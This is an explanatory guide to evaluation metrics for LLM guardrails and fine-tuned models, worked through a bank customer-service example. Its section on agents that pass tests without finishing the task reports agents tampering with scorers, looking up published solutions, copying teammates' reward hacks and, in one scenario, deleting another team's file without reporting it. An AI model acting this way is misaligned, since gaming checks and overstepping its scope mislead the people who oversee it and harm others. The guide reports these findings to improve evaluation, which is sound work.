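# Choosing metrics to evaluate LLM guardrails and fine-tuned models

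## Guardrails, fine-tuned models and the errors they make

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents or hold a conversation. Organisations often adapt an LLM before using it. They may fine-tune it by training it further on examples of a particular task, style or policy. They may also add guardrails, which are components outside the main model that check its inputs, its outputs or both, and block, edit, reroute or log whatever breaks a policy. A policy is a set of written rules for which requests and answers a guardrail should stop.

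A metric that suits one guardrail or fine-tuned model can mislead on another, because its usefulness depends on the task, how often harmful requests arrive, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A bank's customer service assistant, for example, might answer questions about accounts and cards, file disputes over payments a customer doesn't recognise, and prepare transfers for the customer to approve. Its policy might forbid helping anyone commit fraud, disclosing other people's data and giving investment advice. Banks have already built similar systems. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ryt Bank in Malaysia lets customers move money by typing a sentence. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at NatWest in Britain that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments.

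### What fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the desired outputs more probable. A LoRA adapter is a variant that needs less computation because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. Ryt Bank uses four adapters on one in-house model of under ten billion parameters: one for guardrails, one for recognising what the customer wants, one for payments and one for general questions. Chua and colleagues built the part that recognises intent using about 100,000 anonymised examples of how Malaysians write to a bank, including typos and mixed languages, so that it recognises "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as a payment request.

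One of those four adapters is a guardrail. Guardrails are very often fine-tuned models too, but they do a different job from the models they protect, so they need different metrics.

Fine-tuning is optional. Atreya and colleagues instead steered third-party models with written instructions, which are easier to change when policy changes and carry less risk to customers' data. The same task metrics apply to both approaches.

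### One request, from check to check

Suppose a customer writes that someone scammed her out of $200, and asks how scammers get hold of card details and whether she can get her money back. An input guardrail checks the message before the model receives it. The guardrail computes a score for how likely the message is to break the policy, and acts if the score is above a set threshold. A thief might also ask how to get hold of card details, so her message might score 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the message passes.

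The model now looks up the payment, drafts a dispute and writes a reply. An output guardrail then checks the reply for problems such as another customer's details or a promised refund that no bank document supports. If it finds none, the reply goes to the customer.

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), defines a guardrail as a function that takes a prompt, a response or the model's internal signals and returns either "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the system replaces the response with a safe one, such as an apology. An attack succeeds only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model also produces the harmful text. A legitimate customer, however, can be blocked by a mistake in any one check. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of legitimate traffic, independently of each other,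 at least one of them will flag nearly 10% of legitimate customers.

The crudest guardrails match words. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, recall that in 1996 residents of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL because a profanity filter matched an obscene word inside the town's name. Most current guardrail models are language models trained to classify. *Bielik Guard* (2026) lists Llama Guard 3, which covers 14 hazard categories; ShieldGemma; Granite Guardian, which also checks whether the retrieved documents support an answer; and Qwen3Guard (Qwen, 2025), which checks both prompts and responses and has a "controversial" level between safe and unsafe. Two newer models, Shieldstral and PolicyLM-1.7B, take the operator's own policy as part of the input. Shieldstral takes a plain-language question about the content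 and outputs the probability that the answer is "yes", while PolicyLM-1.7B returns a score between 0 and 1 for several categories at once.

### The policy decides what counts as an error

Some guardrails read a policy because no single list of forbidden content fits every product. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* gives the example of content that is fine in a cybersecurity research tool but harmful on a mental-health platform. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that lets an operator narrow, widen or add to its built-in categories while the system runs.

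In banking, the same request can be allowed for one assistant and forbidden for another. Ryt Bank's assistant is meant to handle requests such as transferring ten ringgit to Mike. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of whether assistants stay within their role, includes a sample brief for a "BankHelper" that may explain how to activate a card but may not execute any transaction, so the same transfer request would break its rules. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tests models in a simulated bank whose forty-section manual exempts transfers between a customer's own accounts from screening and gives business accounts a higher refund limit. Someone labelling test cases by common sense would get some of these wrong, which would make the guardrail's score wrong too.

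Labellers and guardrails also need knowledge of the subject. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which presents a guardrail for finance, medicine and law, cites the prompt "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations", which a general-purpose guardrail may not recognise as harmful. A haircut here is a reduction applied to an asset's value to allow for risk, and hiding one can misstate what a firm is worth.

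### What happens after a flag

A flag has no effect until someone attaches an action to it, and the action sets much of what an error costs.

Blocking is the bluntest guardrail action. The customer who lost $200 gets an apology instead of an answer. If the block is a mistake, she gets none of the help she came for and will probably phone the bank.

Redaction removes only the offending part. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails does this by replacing sensitive details with tags such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. A wrong redaction usually does little harm, such as leaving a name out of a call summary, but it is more harmful when it hides the address to which the customer must write. A missed detail is a leak even if the guardrail caught five others in the same message, so it makes sense to count errors per detail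 instead of per message.

Rerouting sends the request to another model. Anthropic passes flagged biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. When a flag is wrong, the user loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries flagged, knowing that many flags would be wrong, because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic later rewrote the policy and retrained the classifier, which cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. That figure counts all fallbacks, so judging how many of the removed flags were mistakes also requires Anthropic's separate check that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests.

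When a guardrail reroutes requests to another model without telling users, they blame the model for a poor answer, and the guardrail's mistake never appears among the complaints. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026, after researchers complained, Anthropic made a similar safeguard visible on requests to help develop frontier AI models. A bank might reroute requests to protect sensitive data. LiteLLM's *Team Bring-Your-Own Guardrails* lists a guardrail that sends such data to a model on the company's own premises. The bank can also hand the conversation to a person, as NatWest's assistant does when a customer shows signs of vulnerability. An unnecessary hand-off takes up staff time, and a missed one may leave someone in distress talking to the assistant.

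Logging, which AWS calls detect mode, records the flag and lets the message through. A wrong flag takes up a reviewer's time, but the customer doesn't notice it. Correct flags don't stop the message at the time either. AWS recommends using this mode to find errors before turning on blocking. Reviewers also have to read a sample of the unflagged messages to find those the guardrail missed.

### The table of errors

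Suppose the bank's reviewers label 1,000 past messages according to the policy and find 100 forbidden and 900 allowed. They then run the input guardrail on all of them, and it flags 90 of the forbidden messages and 45 of the allowed ones.

| | Guardrail flags it | Guardrail lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy forbids it | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
| Policy allows it | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives | 900 |
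| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an allowed item that the guardrail flags, and a false negative is a forbidden item that it lets through. Four metrics come straight out of the table:

- Recall is the share of forbidden items that the guardrail flags: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really break the policy: 90 / 135 = 67%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of allowed items that the guardrail flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
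- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.667 × 0.9 / (0.667 + 0.9) = 0.77.

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 45 wrongly flagged messages. Precision depends on their share of all flags, which is a third, while the false-positive rate is their share of all allowed messages, which is only a twentieth. A reviewer who works through the flags will therefore think the guardrail is poor, while a manager who looks at ordinary customers will think it is rather good. Precision would drop if forbidden messages were rarer than the one in ten assumed here.

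F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A guardrail that flagged everything would have 100% recall and 10% precision. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while F1 is 0.18. But F1 doesn't account for how much harm each type of error causes. Suppose the bank raises the threshold, and the guardrail then flags 80 forbidden messages and 15 allowed ones. Recall falls to 80%, precision rises to 84% and F1 improves to 0.82, but twice as many forbidden messages get through. If these messages ask for instructions for committing fraud, the bank may well prefer the original threshold despite its lower F1.

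Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. It is 94.5% for the guardrail in the table and 90% for one that never flags anything. Atreya and colleagues report that NatWest's input guardrails detected hate speech and attempts to manipulate the model with over 98% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how many of the errors were blocked customers and how many were missed attacks.

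For an input guardrail, Wang and colleagues' "pass guardrail rate" is the share of attacks it lets through, or 100% minus recall on attacks. Their "attack success rate" measures the guardrail and model together, so it can be low because the model refused attacks that the guardrail missed. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* compares a guardrail's flags with labelled examples and computes precision, recall and F1. Its instructions recommend evaluating one stage at a time, with input checks separate from output checks.

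### Three questions that one score tends to merge

All of these numbers measure only whether the guardrail applies its policy, not whether the model does its task or whether the customer or anyone else benefits.

For the bank assistant's task, a natural metric is the share of cases it completes correctly. In the banking part of *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a case counts as a success only if the assistant brought about the right result, such as the correct final state of the bank's records, and told the customer every required fact. A single overall rate can still hide a problem. Ryt Bank tolerates fabricated content in at most 0.5% of cases where money moves and 2% of cases where the customer only asks a general question. Chua and colleagues found fabrications in under 1.5% of production cases, mostly in answers to general questions. A rate just below 1.5% would meet the 2% limit but exceed the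 0.5% limit, so the bank has to count the two kinds of case separately.

Assistants can reach the right outcome far more often than they follow the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with two assistants that file identical disputes over a bank payment. Only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it, as a US regulation requires in such a case, but a check of the final record accepts both. Across seven models and 120 customer-service tasks, 69.3% of runs reached the right outcome and only 13.8% also followed the required process, so about four out of five apparent successes broke at least one rule. The grading is strict, since a single failed requirement fails the run however minor it is, and a failure in the test isn't a legal finding.

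The task score and the guardrail's table don't show whether people end up better off, which is harder to measure. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) separates three layers of evaluation: what the system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society at large. Task success and guardrail recall belong to the first layer. Customer ratings cover part of the second, but they omit victims of misuse, such as someone whose account a fraudster empties with the assistant's help.

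Atreya and colleagues report separate measures of classification, hand-offs and customer experience for NatWest. Classification accuracy on simulated customers improved by up to 30.6% over the bank's older phone-menu system, and precision and recall for hand-offs were above 90%. The bank's own experts played customers and gave separate ratings for satisfaction, empathy and frustration, so how real customers fare is still unknown.

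The system could fail the woman who lost $200 in any of these ways. If the input guardrail mistakes her message for a request for fraud tips and blocks it, the guardrail's false-positive rate rises, but the model's task score doesn't change because the model never received the message. If the message passes and the model disputes the wrong payment, task success falls, but the guardrail's table records no error. If the dispute is correct but the reply doesn't mention the written confirmation, she may never send the letter, and neither the bank's final record nor the guardrail's flags will show that anything went wrong.

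## Metrics for tasks whose answers can be checked

Some of the bank assistant's tasks have right answers that a program can check. It can compare the assistant's category for a message with a reviewer's, or look in the bank's records for the dispute the assistant should have filed. Once people have settled the labels and the metric, any two evaluators will compute the same score from the same outputs, as the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes, but that score may still not measure what the bank needs to know.

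| Application | Desired outcome | Metric that fits | Metric that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Every kind of message reaches the right team | Macro-averaged F1, plus recall for urgent classes | Accuracy, when some classes are rare |
| Data extraction | Each value matches the document | Precision and recall per field | Word overlap with a reference record |
| Structured output | Other software can read the output and gets the right values | Share of outputs that fit the required format and have every field right | Share of outputs that are valid JSON |
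| Code | The program does what the user asked | pass@k: at least one of k attempts passes the tests | Similarity to a reference solution |
| Agents that act through tools | The right change to the records, and no other, every time | pass^k: all k attempts end in the right state | Share of tool calls that run without an error |

### Classification with uneven classes

Suppose that out of 1,000 messages to the bank, 900 are account questions, 80 dispute a payment and 20 report a stolen card. A model that labels every message an account question has an accuracy of 90%, and nobody's stolen card gets blocked. Another model finds most of the rare messages but mislabels more of the ordinary ones:

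| Class | Messages in the class | Messages given this label | Correct labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account question | 900 | 809 | 800 | 0.94 |
| Disputed payment | 80 | 146 | 70 | 0.62 |
| Stolen card | 20 | 45 | 18 | 0.55 |

It gets 888 messages right, so its accuracy is 88.8%, slightly below that of the useless model.

Macro-averaged F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, ranks the models correctly. The second model gets (0.94 + 0.62 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.70. The model that always gives the same answer gets 0.95 for account questions and zero for the other two classes, which averages 0.32. Stolen cards carry a third of the weight in macro-F1, compared with 2% in accuracy.

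A score labelled just "F1" may not have this property, because it could be micro-averaged. Micro-averaged F1 pools the counts of all classes before computing the score, and it equals accuracy when every message gets exactly one label.

Weighting classes equally can also be wrong, because macro-F1 falls as much when a model misclassifies a rare class that hardly matters as when it misses stolen cards. With only 20 stolen-card messages, misclassifying one lowers that class's recall by five percentage points. A bank that worries most about stolen cards should also report results for that class separately. The second model finds 18 of the 20 but also sends 27 other messages to the stolen-card team.

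### Extraction and structured output

To file a dispute, the bank's software needs the amount, the date, the merchant and a few other details from the customer's message. The model usually returns them as JSON, a text format in which every value has a named field. For the customer who lost $200, it might return {"amount": 20.00, "currency": "USD", "date": "2026-11-03"}. This is valid JSON and fits the schema, which specifies the required fields and the type of value in each, but the amount is wrong, so the bank would dispute only $20 of the $200.

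Many systems now restrict the model, token by token, to text that fits the schema. Nearly all outputs are then valid whichever model the bank uses, so the bank can't use the validity rate to choose between models. A schema can also cause errors. If it requires a date the customer didn't give, the model has to make one up unless the schema also accepts an empty value.

Checking the values themselves requires a labelled set of documents. Suppose 100 messages contain 460 values the bank wants, and the model fills in 450 fields, of which 414 match the labels. Field-level precision is 414 / 450 = 92%, and field-level recall is 414 / 460 = 90%. Filling in a date when the message contains none lowers precision, skipping a date that is there lowers recall, and filling in the wrong date for one that is there lowers both.

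The share of records with no errors can be much lower than those figures. If each record has five fields and the model gets each right 92% of the time, independently, only 0.92^5 = 66% of records are fully correct. If a clerk checks every record, the field scores give a fair idea of how much the clerk will have to correct. If the records go straight into the payment system, the share of fully correct records matters more, and the bank should probably also measure accuracy on the amount field separately, because a wrong amount does more harm than a misspelt merchant name.

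Exact match works for a card number but is too strict for many other answers. In Raschka's example, "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings that may both answer the question correctly. It makes sense to convert dates and amounts to one format before comparing them, and to allow a numerical tolerance where the task does. Measuring word overlap instead is riskier, because a record that is correct except for having $2,000 in place of $200 overlaps almost completely with the right one.

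### Code, agents and repeated attempts

Two correct programs may have almost no lines in common, so evaluators run code against unit tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. For agents that use tools (functions that let a model look up or change records), evaluators can check the final state of the records, as *SEATauBench* (2026) does for customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages. Counting the tool calls that run without an error is easier, but the count would include mistakes such as a transfer to the wrong account.

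The same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets and how many have to work. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. pass^k, which *τ-bench* (2024) introduced for customer-service agents, is the probability that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

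pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Over three attempts, an agent with an 80% chance of success per attempt has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.2^3 = 99.2% and a pass^3 of 0.8^3 = 51.2%.

A programmer who asks for three versions of a function and keeps the best one should look at pass@3, since a bad version wastes only the time it takes to reject it. The 99.2% pass@3 score assumes that the programmer can tell which version works. Someone who picks one of the three at random has only an 80% chance of getting a working version. Raschka also notes that pass@k gives the model more attempts than it gets on a single production request, and says the number of attempts should be reported with the score.

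An agent that moves money overnight unsupervised should be evaluated with pass^k, the probability that it does the same job correctly in all k attempts. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents for industrial maintenance, adopts this metric on the grounds that industry needs consistent behaviour and repeated retries are impractical, although its default of k = 1 is just the ordinary success rate. An ordinary success rate of 80% predicts that about 80% of tonight's jobs will go right, but it doesn't measure whether the agent would do the same job correctly every time. For a year of monthly rent payments, k is 12, and the chance that all of them go right is 0.8^12, or about 7%. For a 90% chance of a year without a failure, the agent would need to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

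Nobody knows p exactly, so evaluators run each task n times and count the successes, c. *τ-bench* gives these estimates for each task, to average across tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With 8 successes in 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs, and 56 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 46.7%. The estimate of pass@3 is 100%, because with only two failures any three runs include a success. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51.2%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

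The independence assumption is more doubtful. An agent that always solves eight tasks out of ten and never solves the other two averages 80%, and its pass@3 and pass^3 are also both 80%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share a hidden cause, such as how hard the task is, pass^k is at least as high as the formula for independent attempts gives. By the same reasoning, pass@k is at most as high as its own formula for independent attempts gives. An agent that averages 80% therefore has a pass^3 between 51.2% and 80%, and a pass@3 between 80% and 99.2%.

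Real results can differ greatly from what independent attempts would give. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an earlier result in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. Independent attempts would have given 0.61^8, or about 2%, so the model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. More recent agents are inconsistent too. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54.2% of one group of 48 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 31.2% all three times. It never solved any of another 18 tasks, so both metrics were zero for that group.

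*SEATauBench* measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the single-attempt success rate. This gives 0.64 for the agent whose independent attempts each succeed 80% of the time. An agent that solves the same fifth of the tasks every time would get a perfect 1, so the ratio is hard to interpret without the success rate. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separately measures capability by average success and reliability by the share of tasks solved on every run.

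Both estimates also assume that earlier attempts don't change the outside world for later ones, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. When the bank tests transfers, it has to restore the balances after each attempt, or a payment from one run may leave too little money for the next. Real payments can't be reset this way. If an agent pays a stranger on the first attempt and Mike on the second, pass@2 counts a success even though the customer has lost the money sent to the stranger.

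Repeated attempts also cost money, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes failed attempts, recovery and reviewers' time in the cost of each success. Suppose each attempt costs $0.10 to run and $2 to review. If 80% of attempts succeed, each success costs $2.10 / 0.8, or about $2.63, nearly all of it for review.

### Scoring that allows "I don't know"

If a customer asks whether she can still stop a transfer she made this morning and the assistant isn't sure, it should say so and pass her to a person. But plain accuracy gives "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A team that picks the most accurate model will therefore tend to get one that guesses. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to guessing on a multiple-choice exam.

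Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest a different rule in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Each question comes with a confidence threshold t, and the model is told to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model that has probability c of being right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

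This is above zero only when c is greater than t.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 90% confident, its expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 75% confidence, the expected score is 0. At 60%, it is −0.6, so the model should say "I don't know." A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points, and a threshold of 0 removes it, which makes the score ordinary accuracy.

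Here are two invented models on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy when it answers | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 100% | 70% | −20 |
| Model B | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57% | 60% | 95% | 48 |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Evaluators should report coverage alongside accuracy on answered questions, because a model that answers only one question in a hundred, but answers it correctly, has 100% accuracy on answered questions. Model B's 40 unanswered questions may lead to 40 calls to the bank's staff. The rule gives unanswered questions a neutral score, so the bank should count these calls separately if they are expensive.

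The right threshold t depends on the question. A fairly low t will do for a question about a branch's opening hours, because a wrong answer is only a nuisance. For the customer who wants to stop a transfer, 0.9 seems more reasonable.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the rule on 4,326 short factual questions. They had four models answer every question twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors for all four, but it also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a team that watched only accuracy would have thrown the improvement away. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 61%. With one point off for each mistake, its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers also put the scoring rule in the question, the double check improved the score at every penalty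 they tried. (Where the rule told models always to guess, the check chose the better of the two answers.)

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the double check, so they would have done better by never answering. They were overconfident even though the prompt stated the rule. A bank therefore can't assume that a model will use a threshold well just because the prompt contains one. It needs to measure coverage and errors at several thresholds and check whether the model answers more selectively as the penalty rises.

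One practical objection, which Kalai and colleagues accept, is that real users rarely say how confident they want the model to be. Hedged answers such as "probably, but check with the branch" are also hard to grade as right, wrong or unanswered. Both problems seem manageable for a bank, which can set the threshold for its customers and decide in advance how to grade hedged answers. But of the ten popular public benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where models fix real faults in open-source software and unit tests check whether the fixes work.

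### When passing the test doesn't mean finishing the task

Audits of SWE-bench and its successors have found many unit tests that reject correct programs and many that accept wrong ones, even though unit tests look like the most objective grader available.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified partly to get rid of unfair tests. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), three annotators rated each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 without major problems. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a later audit, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set. The other 362 tasks may well be flawed less often,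 because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed.

A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict or too lax, others because the instructions are incomplete or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version that keeps 642 of the tasks, gives an example. The instructions were to fall back on a directory's name, and two agents that did so returned "Sample.app". The test accepted only "Sample" because the reference solution removed the ".app" ending, a step the instructions didn't mention.

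Lax tests, by contrast, inflate scores by letting incorrect solutions pass. *TestJack* (2026) took solutions that had passed and looked for an additional, confirmed test that each would fail. It found one for 7.6% of the passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro. Counting those solutions as failures lowers the success rate from 80.5% to 74.4% on Verified and from 51.4% to 36.4% on Pro. The share was 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, whose makers wrote their checks from scratch, but that is only 15 of 28 solutions.

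Errors from overly strict and overly lax tests don't cancel out, because they affect different solutions, and they can change how models rank. When SWE-ABS added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before, and all of the top 30 entries changed rank. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks because they required solutions to match details of the reference solution. A team that writes its own tests can check whether they are too strict or too lax by running them on several correct solutions by different people and several deliberately wrong ones.

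Even good tests don't show how an agent got its result. Agents sometimes cheat, for example by tampering with the scorer or taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the tracker's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (both 4.1%), Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small differences in rank mean little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

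In one Gray Swan scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't file a report. A test that measured only free space would have passed it. The bank could make the same mistake by checking only the account named in a task. It should compare all the records before and after each run, and fail any run in which the agent changed something it had no reason to touch.

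Cheating can inflate a success rate considerably. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and audited each run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Looking up a published solution, for example, counted as cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test is meant to imitate. The same search could be acceptable in an office where programmers routinely look things up, so a test has to state which sources an agent may use before anyone can count cases of cheating.

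The cheating rate also depends on what the agent knows about the test and on what other agents are doing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent that rarely cheats alone may therefore cheat often in a team, so a bank that plans to run several agents together should test them together.

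Audits can miss cheats, so a success rate may still be too high after the detected cheats are removed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an LLM judge to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the judge can miss cases. Someone at the bank should read a sample of the runs that passed, including those the judge didn't flag.

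## Metrics for tasks whose answers have to be judged

Many texts could correctly summarise a phone call or explain to a customer how she might get her $200 back, so a program can't compare the assistant's text with one right answer. A person or another model has to judge it, and the score depends partly on the judge and the question the judge answers.

| Application | Desired outcome | Metric that fits | Metric that misleads |
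|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | The reader can safely skip the original | Faithfulness, plus the share of key points covered | Word overlap with a reference summary |
| Answers from retrieved documents | The customer gets a true and sufficient answer | Faithfulness, correctness, completeness and retrieval recall, each reported separately | Faithfulness alone |
| Conversation | People like the new version better than the old one | Pairwise preference between answers of similar length and format | Raw scores from an LLM judge |
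| Professional advice | No customer gets dangerous advice | Expert rubric, with critical items reported separately, and worst-of-k | Average rubric score |
| Whole pieces of work | The client accepts the work as it is | Share of work accepted | Share of rubric items met |

Before language models could grade text, evaluators mostly counted the words an output shared with a reference text. BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, measures how many of the output's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for summaries, mostly measures how many of the reference's words and phrases appear in the output. Both are quick to compute and repeatable, and they worked reasonably well for comparing translation systems over thousands of sentences. They are much worse at showing whether a particular answer is right. If the reference is "The bank can stop the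 payment today", the answer "The bank cannot stop the payment today" matches six of its seven words and scores 86% on single words, while "We are able to halt your transfer before midnight" scores zero.

### Faithful answers can be wrong

A bank's assistant often answers from documents that a search tool retrieves for each question. Faithfulness measures how far the answer keeps to those documents:

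faithfulness = claims the source supports / all claims in the answer

An evaluator splits the answer into factual claims and checks each against the source. A claim that the source doesn't mention counts as unsupported even if it is true.

Suppose the customer who lost $200 asks how to dispute the payment. The search tool finds a guide that the bank replaced last year, and the assistant answers with five claims:

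1. You can file the dispute in the app.
2. You have 120 days from the date of the payment.
3. You need to give the date and amount.
4. The bank replies within ten working days.
5. Filing a dispute is free.

The old guide supports all five. But the current guide allows only 60 days and also requires written confirmation by post. A customer who trusts the answer could wait three months and lose her right to a refund.

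A reviewer decides that a full answer needs four facts: where to file, the deadline, which details to give and where to send the confirmation. The assistant got two right. The current guide has one passage on the deadline and another on the confirmation, but the search tool found neither.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer that the retrieved document supports | 5/5 = 100% |
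| Correctness | Claims in the answer that are true | 4/5 = 80% |
| Completeness | Necessary facts that the answer gives correctly | 2/4 = 50% |
| Retrieval recall | Necessary passages that the search tool found | 0/2 = 0% |

Retraining the model wouldn't help here, because it repeated its source accurately. The bank needs to remove the old guide from the search index. If retrieval recall were high and faithfulness low, the problem would more likely be the model.

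An answer can also be correct but unfaithful. If the model had ignored the old guide and given the 60-day deadline from its training data, correctness would have risen to 100% and faithfulness would have fallen to 80%. The bank may not want that either, since no one could trace the deadline to a document and the model would probably keep giving it after the rule changed.

Faithfulness is easy to raise by writing less. An answer containing only the first claim would also score 100%. Scores also depend on how the evaluator splits the text. If the date and the amount in claim 3 count as two claims, correctness rises from 4/5 to 5/6. Every claim has the same weight, although the deadline matters far more to this customer than the reply time. For summaries, retrieval recall doesn't apply because the model has the whole source, but measuring completeness still requires a list of points the summary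 must include.

### Preferences and rubrics

One way to measure what faithfulness doesn't, such as whether a reply is clear, tactful or good advice, is to show people two answers to the same message and ask which is better. On the public site Chatbot Arena, users vote between answers from two anonymous models. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins.

Preference tests work well for choosing between two versions of a conversational assistant. They need no list of criteria, so they can reveal faults nobody thought of in advance. But a win rate only compares the two versions and doesn't measure how good either one is. The new version can win 60% of comparisons while both give customers the wrong deadline. Voters may also reward a pleasant answer whose errors they can't spot, which is a serious weakness in subjects like medicine or law.

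Expert rubrics take longer to make but measure each answer against a fixed standard. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and the grader marks only whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

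A bank's rubric for the message about the $200 might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells her to block the card now | +5 | Yes |
| Gives the right deadline | +4 | Yes |
| Says where to send the written confirmation | +3 | No |
| Explains the steps in plain words | +2 | Yes |
| Promises that she will get the money back | −6 | Yes |

The answer scores (5 + 4 + 2 − 6) / 14 = 36%. Without the promise, it would have scored 79%. The negative item matters because, if the rubric listed only desirable features, an answer could score well for being long and thorough even if it also contained something harmful.

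The point values are still a matter of judgement, and a total can hide a critical failure. An answer that gets everything right except telling her to block the card scores 9/14, or 64%, even though the thief can still use the card. It makes sense to report such items separately. HealthBench has a subset for this purpose, with 3,671 examples and 34 predefined criteria for critical behaviour, such as referring someone to emergency care. Several physicians validated these criteria.

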